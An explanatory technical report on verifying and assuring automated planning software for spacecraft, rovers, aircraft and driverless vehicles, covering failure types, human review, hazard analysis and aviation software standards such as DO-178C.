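# Assuring AI Planning Software in Mission-Critical Systems

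## What planning software does and how it can fail

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will reach a goal. A planner is software that searches for a sequence or schedule of such actions. NASA first gave one control of a spacecraft in 1999. Engineers have since built planners for satellites, a space observatory and a Mars rover, and related methods choose manoeuvres for aircraft and driverless vehicles. On some of these machines, nobody looks at a plan before the machine starts to act on it. A bad plan can then make a mission fail or cause a fatal road accident, so whoever deploys a planner needs good evidence beforehand that its plans will be sound.

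### A satellite with one picture to take

In a simple example, a satellite has a camera behind a protective cover. The satellite starts out pointing at Earth, its home direction, with the cover closed. Scientists want an image of a target elsewhere in the sky. The satellite may turn only while the cover is closed, because turning with it open could point the camera at the Sun.

Three facts describe the satellite at any moment: where it points, whether the cover is open, and whether it holds the image. For each action the satellite can perform, an engineer writes down the conditions that must hold beforehand and the action's effects on those facts.

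| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to target | Pointing home; cover closed | Pointing at target |
| Open cover | Cover closed | Cover open |
| Take image | Pointing at target; cover open | Image stored |
| Close cover | Cover open | Cover closed |
| Turn home | Pointing at target; cover closed | Pointing home |

The goal is that the satellite holds the image and points home.

A planner can find a plan by trial. In the starting state, only two actions have their conditions met: turning to the target and opening the cover. Opening the cover first does not help, because the satellite cannot turn with the cover open and can only close it again. The search therefore continues from the turn. Once the satellite points at the target, it can open the cover and take the image. It must then close the cover before turning home, which completes the goal. The plan has five steps: turn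 to target, open cover, take image, close cover, turn home. The planner works out this order from the actions' conditions and effects. The cover ends up closed for the same reason, although the goal does not require it.

*Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) formally defines a planning problem as a triple (D, s₀, g), where D describes the available actions, s₀ is the initial state and g is the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₀, a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from s₀ through a series of states to one in which g holds. A safety rule applies to the whole series of states, so a plan can reach its goal and still be unsafe.

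Real planning problems also involve durations and resources. Zhang, Craig and Waldrop (2026), in *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory*, list the limits on a spacecraft that studies the outermost layer of Earth's atmosphere. The spacecraft needs ten minutes to turn and settle between targets and thirty seconds to change a filter. It must not take images continuously for more than eight hours in positions where it uses more power than its solar panels supply.

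### The parts of a planning system

The planner is a general-purpose search program. Everything specific to the satellite is in the table. This table is the domain model, the description of actions, their conditions and effects, and the limits that the planner uses. With a table about cranes and containers, the same program can plan for a port. The planner's output is the plan, which is five actions in order in this example but can also be a schedule with times. An executive then carries out the plan by issuing commands and monitoring their results. The planner, domain model and executive together make up the planning system.

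On real machines, the names do not always match these distinctions. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the On Board Planner of NASA's Perseverance rover, which consists of two pieces of software. The scheduler places activities in order of priority, without revising earlier placements. The "plan controller" is in effect an executive. It starts an activity early if the previous one ends early, delays it if the previous one runs long, and leaves the scheduler to find a new place for an activity that has slipped too far. Anyone asking for evidence about "the planner" on such a machine should check which of the two the evidence covers.

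### Manoeuvre planners and ready-made policies

Driverless vehicles use a different kind of planner. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes a modular design in which planning comes after the software that predicts what other road users will do and before the software that controls the steering and brakes. The planner's main output is a trajectory, a path through space and time, rather than a list of named actions. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) treats finding a trajectory as an optimal control problem, in which the planner must get the best score on an objective function, given a model of how the vehicle moves and the need to avoid collisions. The vehicle model takes the place of the domain model and can be wrong in the same way.

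These trajectories are short-lived. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how FrenetiX, a research trajectory planner, computes a new one at every control cycle even when the old one would still work. Any check on the trajectories has to keep the same pace. Kapse contrasts modular designs with end-to-end ones, in which a single learned component turns sensor data directly into driving commands. End-to-end designs may have no separate plan to check.

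A policy computed in advance gives an action for every state the machine may meet. For the satellite, it would be a table of eight rows, one for each combination of pointing, cover and image, with the next action in each. The aircraft system ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, works this way. Its developers divide possible encounters into discrete states and compute a value for each advisory in each state. They load the resulting table onto the aircraft, which looks up the best advisory in flight, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains. The older system, TCAS, applies hand-written rules to straight-line projections of the two flight paths.

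A policy is computed before take-off, so the aircraft cannot run out of time searching for a plan in flight. A policy also specifies what to do when events take an unexpected turn, whereas a plan assumes that they will go roughly as modelled. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that traditional path planning performs poorly compared with such policies where chance plays a large part. But a policy is only as good as the model used to compute it. A wrong assumption about how pilots respond, for example, could distort entries throughout the table.

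### Five ways to fail

A planner can fail by finding no plan within its time limit or by producing an incorrect one, according to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000). Smith, Feather and Muscettola worked on the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in 1999. They write that a plan will be correct if the domain model entails the requirements and the planner enforces the model, but someone must still make sure that the requirements are complete and right. There are therefore five types of failure, which need different checks: the planner finds no plan in time, the requirements are incomplete or wrong, the domain model does not entail them, the planner does not enforce the model, or a good plan goes wrong during execution.

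| Failure | On the satellite | Checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence failure: no plan within the time limit | The request lists twenty targets and time runs out | Testing the planner; a safe fallback in operation |
| Engine error: the plan breaks the domain model | The plan turns the satellite with the cover open, although the model rules this out | An independent plan validator |
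| Model error: the plan obeys a wrong domain model | The modeller left "cover closed" out of the conditions for turning | Checking the domain model; tests against separately written requirements; run-time monitoring |
| Requirements error: the stated requirements are wrong or incomplete | Nobody wrote down that the cover must stay closed when the target lies close to the Sun | Expert review; the hazard analysis behind the safety case |
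| Execution error: a good plan goes wrong when the machine carries it out | The cover jams and the executive starts the turn anyway | Testing the executive; run-time monitoring |

Convergence failures are impossible to rule out. The space a planner must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so, as Smith and colleagues point out, there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. The satellite has eight possible states with one picture to take and about 44 million with twenty targets. For the Carruthers observatory, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of possible 60-day schedules, built up image by image, has about 25,000 digits. Grouping the images into ready-made blocks cuts this to about 2,280 digits, and excluding at each step the blocks that would break a power limit or run into a blackout period cuts it to about 1,380.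 Testing can show that a planner copes with the likely inputs and most of the others, but the machine still needs something safe to do when no plan arrives.

A planner may also fail to find a plan because none exists. If the table omits "close cover", the satellite can never turn home with its image, and a longer search will not help. On a large problem, the operator cannot easily tell this failure from a search that was too slow.

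Engine errors and model errors can produce the same plan. Suppose a plan is to turn to the target, open the cover, take an image and turn home. The last turn breaks the safety rule because the cover is still open. If the domain model contains the condition on turning, the planner has a bug, and a plan validator, a separate program that checks plans against the domain model, will find the fault. If the modeller forgot the condition, the planner has worked correctly, and the validator will miss the fault because it uses the same faulty model. Worse, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will then choose this one every time, since leaving the cover open saves a step.

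Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so they wrote a second specification, a small set of requirements in formal logic. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English. A test oracle, a program that automatically decides whether a test output is correct, then checked the plans against the logical version.

A planning model that is too cautious will pass a safety check but still waste much of what the machine could do. Before the On Board Planner, Mars rover teams scheduled activities using deliberately pessimistic estimates of time and energy. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took on average 28% less time than planned.

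Checks that compare the system with its requirements can't detect an error in the requirements themselves. If the rule about targets close to the Sun is missing from the requirements, it will probably be missing from the model, the tests and the monitor. Finding the omission takes people who know the instrument, and an analysis that starts from the hazards (states of the system that could lead to harm or to loss of the mission) and derives the rules that would prevent them.

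Execution errors often result from missing small distinctions. On Perseverance, operators can make an activity depend on an earlier one having succeeded, or only on its having finished. The satellite's turn home must wait until the cover has actually closed. An executive that waits only for the close command to finish will turn the satellite even if the cover has jammed, although every step in the plan is correct.

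### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that the requirements and the domain model fit the real world and the users' needs. For the satellite, verification would show that no plan turns it while the cover is open. Validation would check whether a closed cover protects the camera during a turn, and whether the real spacecraft turns as the model describes.

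Writers use "verification" and "validation" in different ways, which can mislead readers. Parjan and Gaines use "verification" for comparing software with its specification, and "validation" for comparing it with requirements and project goals. A plan validator, despite its name, does verification in the sense given here, because it compares a plan with a domain model but doesn't check whether the model is true. When a supplier reports that a planner is "validated", it is worth asking what the supplier compared, and with what.

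Assurance is the work of building evidence-based confidence that a system is safe and does its job. For the first release of On Board Planner, engineers kept a matrix that linked each requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it, and reviewers had to approve the results before they counted. The test campaign covered 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies. The team dealt with each anomaly by changing the flight software or finding a workaround, such as a new rule for operators. A reviewer can use such a matrix to trace each claim to its evidence, but even a complete matrix provides no evidence about requirements that nobody thought of.

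### Why ordinary software checks fit poorly

Rover operators used to send up a fixed master sequence of commands, which engineers could review line by line. A planner generates its own sequence as it runs. Before the Deep Space 1 experiment, Smith, Millar and colleagues warned in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that autonomous flight software poses testing problems that traditional flight software does not.

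The most obvious difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A planner's input includes the goals, the starting state and the start time, and often the durations of individual actions. Smith and colleagues had to deal with billions of possible inputs and outputs for one fairly small spacecraft experiment. Nearly 25 years later, Parjan and Gaines still listed the need to reduce an unbounded range of conditions to a finite number of tests among their main challenges.

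Testers of conventional software face large input spaces too, and often measure how thorough they have been by code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests have run. This measures the wrong thing for a planner, because the planner's behaviour depends on the domain model, which the engine reads as data. The satellite's five-step problem might run most of the lines in a simple search engine even if the modeller had forgotten the condition on turning. In 2000 Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure designed for planning systems.

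It is also hard to say in advance what the right output is. If the satellite has two targets, it can photograph either one first, and both plans are correct. A stored answer is therefore of little use, and the tester needs an oracle that can judge any plan the software produces.

In their preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote that most errors are in domain models, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate. This is plausible because the engine stays largely the same from one application to the next, so there is time to find its bugs, while someone has to write a new domain model each time. This is a good reason to check the model first.

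However, the preface appeals to experience and gives no count. Of the 193 Deep Space 1 bugs that Smith and colleagues tabulated, 57 were in the planning engine, which is a reason not to trust the engine too much. An engine that has been used for years probably deserves more trust than a new one, but independently checking its plans costs far less than losing a spacecraft.

### Planners in the field

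- 1999: Remote Agent, the software on Deep Space 1, planned part of the probe's cruise on board.
- From 2003: planning software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite retargeted the spacecraft in response to events that it had detected from orbit.
- Since October 2023: On Board Planner has scheduled Perseverance's activities, heating and sleep. Waldram (2025), in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*, describes the wider system of flight and ground software that lets the rover adjust to temperature swings and to activities that fail or end off schedule.
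- July 2025: the small satellite CogniSAT-6 looked ahead along its orbit, detected clouds and chose where to point its camera for a clear view. The whole cycle took 60 to 90 seconds with no human involved, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). This was a flight test, with use on a science mission still to come.
- Since September 2025: a neural network has been the default scheduler for the Carruthers observatory. In experiments 99% of its schedules met every constraint without repair, and the rest lacked some of the required images. It runs on the ground, and Zhang and colleagues report that the operations and science teams each check a schedule independently before anyone sends it to the spacecraft.
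- December 2025: Perseverance drove a route that an AI system had planned from orbital images and terrain data, as *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) recounts.

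## How much the planner may decide, and why the need for evidence grows with its authority

A planner's authority is the range of its decisions that take effect without a person's agreement. If a planner only suggests an order of observations to an engineer, who then writes the commands, a bad suggestion does damage only if the engineer accepts it. If its plans go straight to the executive, the software that carries them out, one bad plan may be enough to do damage. Whoever deploys a planner should therefore decide how much authority it has before choosing tests or standards.

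### Five steps of authority

| Step | On the satellite | What stands between a bad plan and the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The planner advises | An engineer writes the plan and asks the planner for suggestions | The engineer's judgement on every action |
| People approve each plan | The planner writes the plan; an operator reads it and sends it | The operator's review, then software checks |
| Plans run without review | The plan goes straight to the executive | Software checks |
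| The system replans after faults | The cover jams and the planner works out what to do next | Software checks, in conditions that engineers may not have foreseen |
| The system sets its own goals | The satellite detects a flare and decides to photograph it | Software checks, and limits on goals that people wrote in advance |

Real systems can be on different steps for different decisions. Perseverance's On Board Planner changes the schedule without review, even after an activity has failed, but people on Earth choose the activities. The satellite CogniSAT-6 picked its own camera targets, but people had written the rule for what makes a good target. Labels can also mislead. ACAS X only advises pilots, but a pilot with seconds to avoid a collision can hardly review the advice. It is safer to set the step separately for each kind of decision, and to check whether the person nominally in charge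 has the time and information to reject it.

The European space standards have an official scale. ECSS (2025), the body that writes them, grades spacecraft from E1 to E4 by how they carry out normal operations:

- E1: the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, apart from some stored commands for safety.
- E2: the spacecraft works through a timetable of commands prepared on the ground.
- E3: it also responds to events, for example by running stored procedures.
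- E4: it works towards goals and replans its mission on board.

This scale describes what happens on board, so it is a poor guide to the authority of a planner on the ground. A spacecraft that follows a ground planner's timetable is at E2 whether a team has studied every line or none. E4 also has no separate grade for a system that picks its own goals. The standard does let people take authority back, because it requires that operators be able to switch off each autonomous function individually. In normal modes, the function must then stay off until they switch it on again.

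### What a review is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 1,000 is hazardous, reviewers catch nine in ten of the hazardous plans, and the machine runs one plan a day. A hazardous plan would then run about once every 10,000 days. For any planner, the average interval in days is 1 / (*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)), where *n* is the number of plans a day, *p* is the share of plans that are hazardous, and *c* is the share of hazardous plans that reviewers catch.

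| Arrangement | A hazardous plan runs every | Hazardous share needed for one in 10,000 days | Clean tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, 1 plan a day | 10,000 days (27 years) | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Unreviewed, 1 plan a day | 1,000 days | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Unreviewed, 20 plans a day | 50 days | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Dropping the review makes hazardous plans ten times as frequent, and running 20 plans a day multiplies that by 20. The planner must then be 200 times as reliable to restore the original rate. The last column uses the standard statistical rule that if every test in a random sample passes, the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. This rule works only if the tests resemble the problems the planner will face.

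Twenty plans a day is close to current practice. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average. Chien (2025) reported 10,688 scheduling cycles in 656 Martian days in an earlier talk with the same title. Even if all of those schedules were safe, the statistical rule would support only the claim that fewer than about 1 in 3,600 are hazardous. Almost two years of safe operation on Mars is therefore far too little to show a hazardous share of 1 in 200,000. Evidence for a claim that strong has to come from elsewhere, such as independent checks on each plan.

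This calculation is rough because successive schedules on the same day have much in common, so 20 of them probably carry fewer than 20 independent chances of error, and a revision may remove a bad activity before it starts. The reviewers' catch rate can also change, since someone who has approved hundreds of good plans in a row may read the next one less closely. If reviewers catch only half of the hazardous plans, one runs every 2,000 days instead of every 10,000, even though the planner produces no more of them.

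A planner that also replans after faults needs still more evidence, because it then works from unusual states that testers have probably covered least. If a fault occurs every ten days and one recovery plan in 50 is hazardous, the planner produces a hazardous recovery plan every 500 days, which is twice as often as for unreviewed daily plans. Normal operations provide little evidence about how often recovery plans are hazardous, so fault recovery needs separate tests.

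A system that sets its own goals can produce a correct plan for a goal nobody wanted. Checking the plan against the domain model will not reveal this. Someone has to write requirements for the goals and then show that the system meets those requirements.

### MAPGEN and the approval meeting

Reviewers can only catch errors in plans they understand, as the users of MAPGEN found. MAPGEN was the ground software that helped plan each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by the software's developers, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that the operations team had only 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose objectives, build a plan and turn it into commands. A specialist known as the Tactical Activity Planner presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised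 it. The Tactical Activity Planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign it off.

MAPGEN could automatically build a whole plan with close to the maximum number of observations, but the specialists rarely used this function. In early tests, people found a fully automatic plan too hard to analyse in the time available. Its unintuitive structure also made it difficult to explain at the meeting. The plan did not reflect preferences that nobody had managed to put in the domain model, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

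The specialists usually added a few observations at a time, while MAPGEN moved other activities as needed to keep to the rules. The result was often similar to the plan MAPGEN would have generated automatically, but the specialists had followed how it was built and could answer questions about it. They had more trouble finding out why MAPGEN refused a request. Its explanation was a set of conflicting constraints, sometimes hundreds of them, and in practice only the developers used these explanations when working on plans. Bresina and colleagues considered the need for better explanations their clearest lesson.

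The software still had to be validated even though people stayed in charge. Brat and Jonsson report in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* that mission managers were slow to accept MAPGEN, and that validation was one of the critical obstacles. Careful testing met the mission's requirements, but Brat and Jonsson thought a better process was clearly needed. They also sympathised with the managers, because NASA had lost both spacecraft of its 1998 Mars Surveyor mission, at a cost of over $300 million, even though the spacecraft had fairly simple systems.

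MAPGEN warranted thorough testing even though its plans went through an approval meeting. The people at the meeting could judge whether a plan made scientific sense, but they relied on software to track the constraints. Reviewers are probably least likely to catch errors in work that the software has taken over.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs Perseverance, also kept the final decision when it tried a very different kind of planner. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic. A route is a series of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose the waypoints and usually place them no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

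Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Unlike the satellite's planner, a model like Claude has no separate table of actions and conditions that an engineer can inspect, so the evidence must come mostly from checks on the route.

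According to Anthropic, the engineers who reviewed the routes made only minor changes. Images from the ground, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. People therefore helped plan the route that the rover received, although JPL's description of the AI as creating a route without input from human route planners may be true of the first version.

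The team also ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this check was meant to ensure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic makes the wider claim that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

Such a simulation can expose an invalid command or a route that would take the rover somewhere unintended. It can predict only the hazards included in its terrain model. The team tracked half a million variables to watch the simulated rover closely, but this did not establish that the simulated ground matched the real ground.

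Human planners have the same difficulty. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rover team, on the climb out of Jezero Crater, expected a hill called Summerland Trail to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than expected, and the wheels slipped so badly that many drives stopped early. Those drives would have passed a simulation that assumed firm soil.

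Perseverance's own AutoNav software also protects it by mapping obstacles as the rover moves and steering between the waypoints. AutoNav has evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of the distance driven, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing possible paths during the drive of 10 December. AutoNav detects obstacles by their shape and avoids zones that people have marked as forbidden, so it could still miss unmarked loose sand that looks flat.

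The two drives are therefore evidence that the whole arrangement of model, drivers, simulation and AutoNav works. They are weak evidence about how Claude's routes would fare without the drivers, and two successes would be a very small sample even for that arrangement. It is still useful, because the engineers estimate that it will halve the time spent on route planning, and it leaves the decision with them.

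### The case for more authority

The usual argument for giving spacecraft more authority is distance. At the time of the December drives, a signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a question and its answer took at least 40. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* that a reply from the ground may arrive too late to act on. Brat and Jonsson add that some missions, such as long explorations of the moons of the outer planets, would be impossible if people had to direct everything.

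On Earth, a planner may have to act too quickly to wait for approval, as when a driverless car computes a new trajectory at every control cycle or an aircraft is about to collide with another.

Giving a planner more authority can also make a machine more productive. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover has spent much less time idle since On Board Planner took over. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%.

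Human review has limits as well. MAPGEN's users could not properly analyse a fully automatic plan in the time they had, and a mission cannot count on keeping its reviewers. In little more than a year, 25 people left the team that operates Perseverance's wheels, arm and drill. Maimone and colleagues write that, because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of them.

These are good arguments, but they support less than they may seem to. Signal delay rules out steering a rover from Earth, but drivers can still review a route before sending it, as they did with Claude's. A rover in trouble can usually stop and wait for instructions, unlike a lander during descent. ECSS requires spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a set period, typically ten days or more in deep space, but a stored timetable can meet that requirement without any onboard planning.

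A planner is no more reliable because human review of its plans is weak. Even a reviewer who catches only half of the hazardous plans halves the number that run. The better objection to weak review is that it gives false confidence. If developers assume in the safety case that reviewers catch nine in ten hazardous plans, but reviewers catch only one in ten, hazardous plans will run nine times as often as expected. Openly dropping the review would at least force the developers to find other evidence.

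Specialists have not settled how much a planner should be allowed to decide. The programme for *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, a KISS course held at the California Institute of Technology in October 2026, included the limitations of current verification methods and the question of whether autonomy is essential.

A sensible approach is to give a planner authority only over decisions that cannot wait or that people make badly, and to set limits on each. Wang and colleagues recommend specifying who may approve or cancel an action, and what the machine may do by itself when help arrives too late. For some decisions, policy restricts the planner's authority however good the evidence is. The US directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires room for human judgement over the use of force.

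The On Board Planner gained its authority gradually. The team tested its basic capabilities on Mars three times between May and July 2023, and it took over in October. The developers also rejected a feature that would have adjusted the planner's timing to its expected running time. Chien reports that they judged the gain too small to justify the extra software complexity, including the work of verifying it. More teams should make this comparison before adding a feature, since each new freedom for the planner requires more evidence.

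### Listing hazards and rating their severity

The review calculation counts hazardous plans, but some hazards are far more serious than others. An analysis should begin with the losses people want to prevent, such as losing the satellite or its camera, and work back to the states that could lead to them. Safety engineers usually rate each hazard by its worst credible effect, on a scale of about four grades.

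| Hazard | Worst effect | Severity | Planning decisions that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery runs too low | The satellite shuts down for good | Catastrophic | Scheduling too much work away from sunlight |
| The open camera points at the Sun | Sunlight destroys the camera | Critical | Turning with the cover open; choosing a target too near the Sun |
| The image memory fills up | The satellite misses some images | Minor | Taking images faster than it can send them home |

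The last column connects severity with authority. A planner that can cause a catastrophic hazard on its own needs the strongest evidence. It needs less if a simple independent device would prevent the harm, but the device then needs evidence too. Engineers working on the Earth Observing-1 satellite made a table matching hazards with safeguards.

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what could fail. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they consider how each component could fail and what would follow. For example, the cover motor might jam or a sensor might stick. In a fault tree, they start from the hazard and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. These methods suit hardware, which wears out and often has a known failure rate. They are less helpful when a planner runs exactly as designed and makes a dangerous decision. An analyst can list "produces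 a wrong plan" as a failure mode, but that doesn't explain when or why it would happen.

The loss of Mars Polar Lander shows how a mission can fail without any component breaking. The review board concluded that, most likely, the landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still above the surface.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues at MIT, looks for unsafe decisions as well as failures. The analysts first identify losses and hazards. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the machine, including the commands each controller gives and the information it gets back. For the satellite, the controllers would be the operator, the planner and the executive. The analysts next consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For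 the command to turn, they might find the following:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The cover has jammed open and the Sun is drifting into view, but the satellite does not turn away |
| Given when unsafe | The satellite turns across the Sun with the cover open |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The turn starts while the cover is still closing |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The satellite stops partway, with the camera facing the Sun |

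The safety rule in the first example is itself faulty. It forbids every turn with the cover open, including the one turn that would save the camera, so a planner that obeyed it would let the camera burn. Finding this requirements error in an analysis is much cheaper than finding it in orbit.

Finally, the analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe command. These include errors in the domain model or the executive, and human mistakes, such as an operator approving a plan based on an old sensor reading. Each cause leads to a requirement, in this last case a limit on how old the reading may be.

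STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot supply the numbers for a calculation like the one about reviewers. It also depends on analysts who know the machine well enough to draw the diagram correctly. A project with a planner will usually need STPA for the planner's decisions and a failure-based analysis for the hardware.

The analysts should repeat their analysis whenever the planner gains authority, because removing a reviewer also removes whatever that person knew. In the December drives, the drivers had ground-level images that Claude lacked. If JPL dropped the drivers' review, it would have to give Claude those images or find another way to protect the rover from the sand.

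## Standards and precedents for aircraft and spacecraft

The amount of evidence a standard requires depends on how engineers have rated the hazards. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, the US standards body for avionics. Space projects usually follow NASA's rules or those of ECSS. None of these documents has a chapter on planners, so a planner's developers must work out what each requirement means for software that decides by searching, then persuade the authority that their interpretation is correct.

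### Software levels on aircraft

The worst effect of a failure sets a limit on how often the failure may occur, and it sets the level of any software that could cause it. These are the limits for large aircraft:

| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
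| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is something the developers must show, for example that the source code matches the design. At Level D they mainly have to show that the software meets its top-level requirements. Level C adds objectives for the design and the code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but someone other than the author must do many more of the checks, and the coverage rule is much stricter.

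Suppose a line of ordinary flight code allows the satellite to turn home if it points at the target and the cover is closed. Level C requires a test that runs the line. Level B requires tests that cover both outcomes, with the turn allowed and not allowed. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

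Nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so the whole fleet needs about 13 years to fly a billion hours. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any level, and a supplier who presents Level A as proof of meeting the limit has misread the standard. Level A means that the developers have taken as much care as the industry knows how to require.

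### Domain model: code, data or requirement?

The search engine and the executive are ordinary programs, so DO-178C applies to them as usual. The domain model is harder to classify under the standard.

DO-178C has a category called parameter data for tables and settings that change what a program does without changing its code. A domain model fits this description well. The data is assigned the same software level as the program that uses it, and the developers must check that every element is correct. They may also verify the data separately from the program, so that a new domain model does not require them to re-examine all the evidence about the planning engine, but only if they can verify all the behaviour that the data produces. This is easy enough for a table of sensor settings, but it is most of the difficulty in assuring a domain model.

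DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, says that a model used as requirements must be developed from other requirements written outside it. The planner's model could be used this way, since it lists what the planner may do. Without the DO-331 rule, the team would only have to show that the planner obeys the model, and a condition missing from the model would not count as an error.

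The model could also be treated as source code in an unusual language. The coverage rules ought then to apply to it, although ordinary coverage tools cannot measure its coverage.

The most defensible choice is probably to manage the model as data and review it as a set of requirements. The team gives it a version number, assigns it the same assurance level as the planner, and traces every condition in it to a separately written rule.

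### Traceability, coverage and time limits

Traceability means that a reviewer can follow each requirement down to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. For the satellite, the rule that the open camera must never sweep across the Sun leads to the condition "cover closed" on both turns. The engine's code traces back to requirements such as "return only plans that obey the model", so the planner meets the traceability requirement so far.

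A planner's decisions are harder to trace than its code. The satellite's plan closes the cover before the turn home, but that sequence appears in neither the code nor the requirements. In conventional software, a programmer wrote the response to each situation, so tracing the code reveals much of the behaviour. With a planner, an auditor can trace every requirement to the code and still have little idea what the machine will do on a given day.

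Structural coverage of the engine has the same weakness, but DO-178C also requires the tests to cover every element of the parameter data, and a careful team could extend this to the model's conditions. The satellite's table has eight conditions. For each one, the team would look for a problem that the planner gets wrong if the condition is missing. If the modeller forgot "cover closed" on the turn to the target, the obvious test, a request that starts with the cover closed, could miss the mistake. That request has two five-step solutions, one safe and one unsafe, and the planner may return the safe one. A request that starts with the cover open exposes the mistake, because the faulty model then allows a plan two steps shorter than the correct one. DO-178C does not require this measure, so the developers would have to propose it.

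DO-178C calls for developers to analyse their software's worst-case execution time, but this analysis gives no useful bound for a search that grows exponentially. Developers can instead require the planner to stop after, say, two seconds and report that it has no plan. They can verify that requirement, and the rest of the system must then safely handle any failure to converge in time.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. Developers must also justify every assumption and still run some tests on the real hardware. Proof suits the small parts of a planning system best, because proving something about a large search engine takes much more work. The satellite has eight states, so a program can check the safety rule in all of them.

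### Planners on the ground

DO-330 is the standard for qualifying tools that engineers use to make or check software. Qualifying a tool means showing that people can rely on its output without checking it. Whether a ground planner counts as a tool depends on where its output goes.

| What the planner does | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Computes a table of actions or a set of emergency routes that becomes part of the aircraft's approved software | A development tool, which needs qualification from TQL-1 (for Level A software) to TQL-4 (for Level D) |
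| Generates scenarios for testing flight software | A verification tool, usually at TQL-5, the lightest grade |
| Writes a new plan for each flight | Part of the operational system and not a tool; in air traffic control, DO-278A applies |

TQL-1 is nearly as demanding as Level A, and few teams would want to put a large search engine through it. They can avoid doing so by checking the engine's output. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), wrote in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Otherwise, the qualification should match the risk.

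If a program does the checking, people rely on that program. It can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so TQL-5 is normally enough. Level A and B software normally needs TQL-4 if the team also uses the program's results to skip other checks. A plan validator is far smaller than a planner, so qualifying the validator instead takes less work.

However, the word "fully" limits it, because a validator that uses the planner's domain model also shares any errors in that model. The model therefore has to be justified separately.

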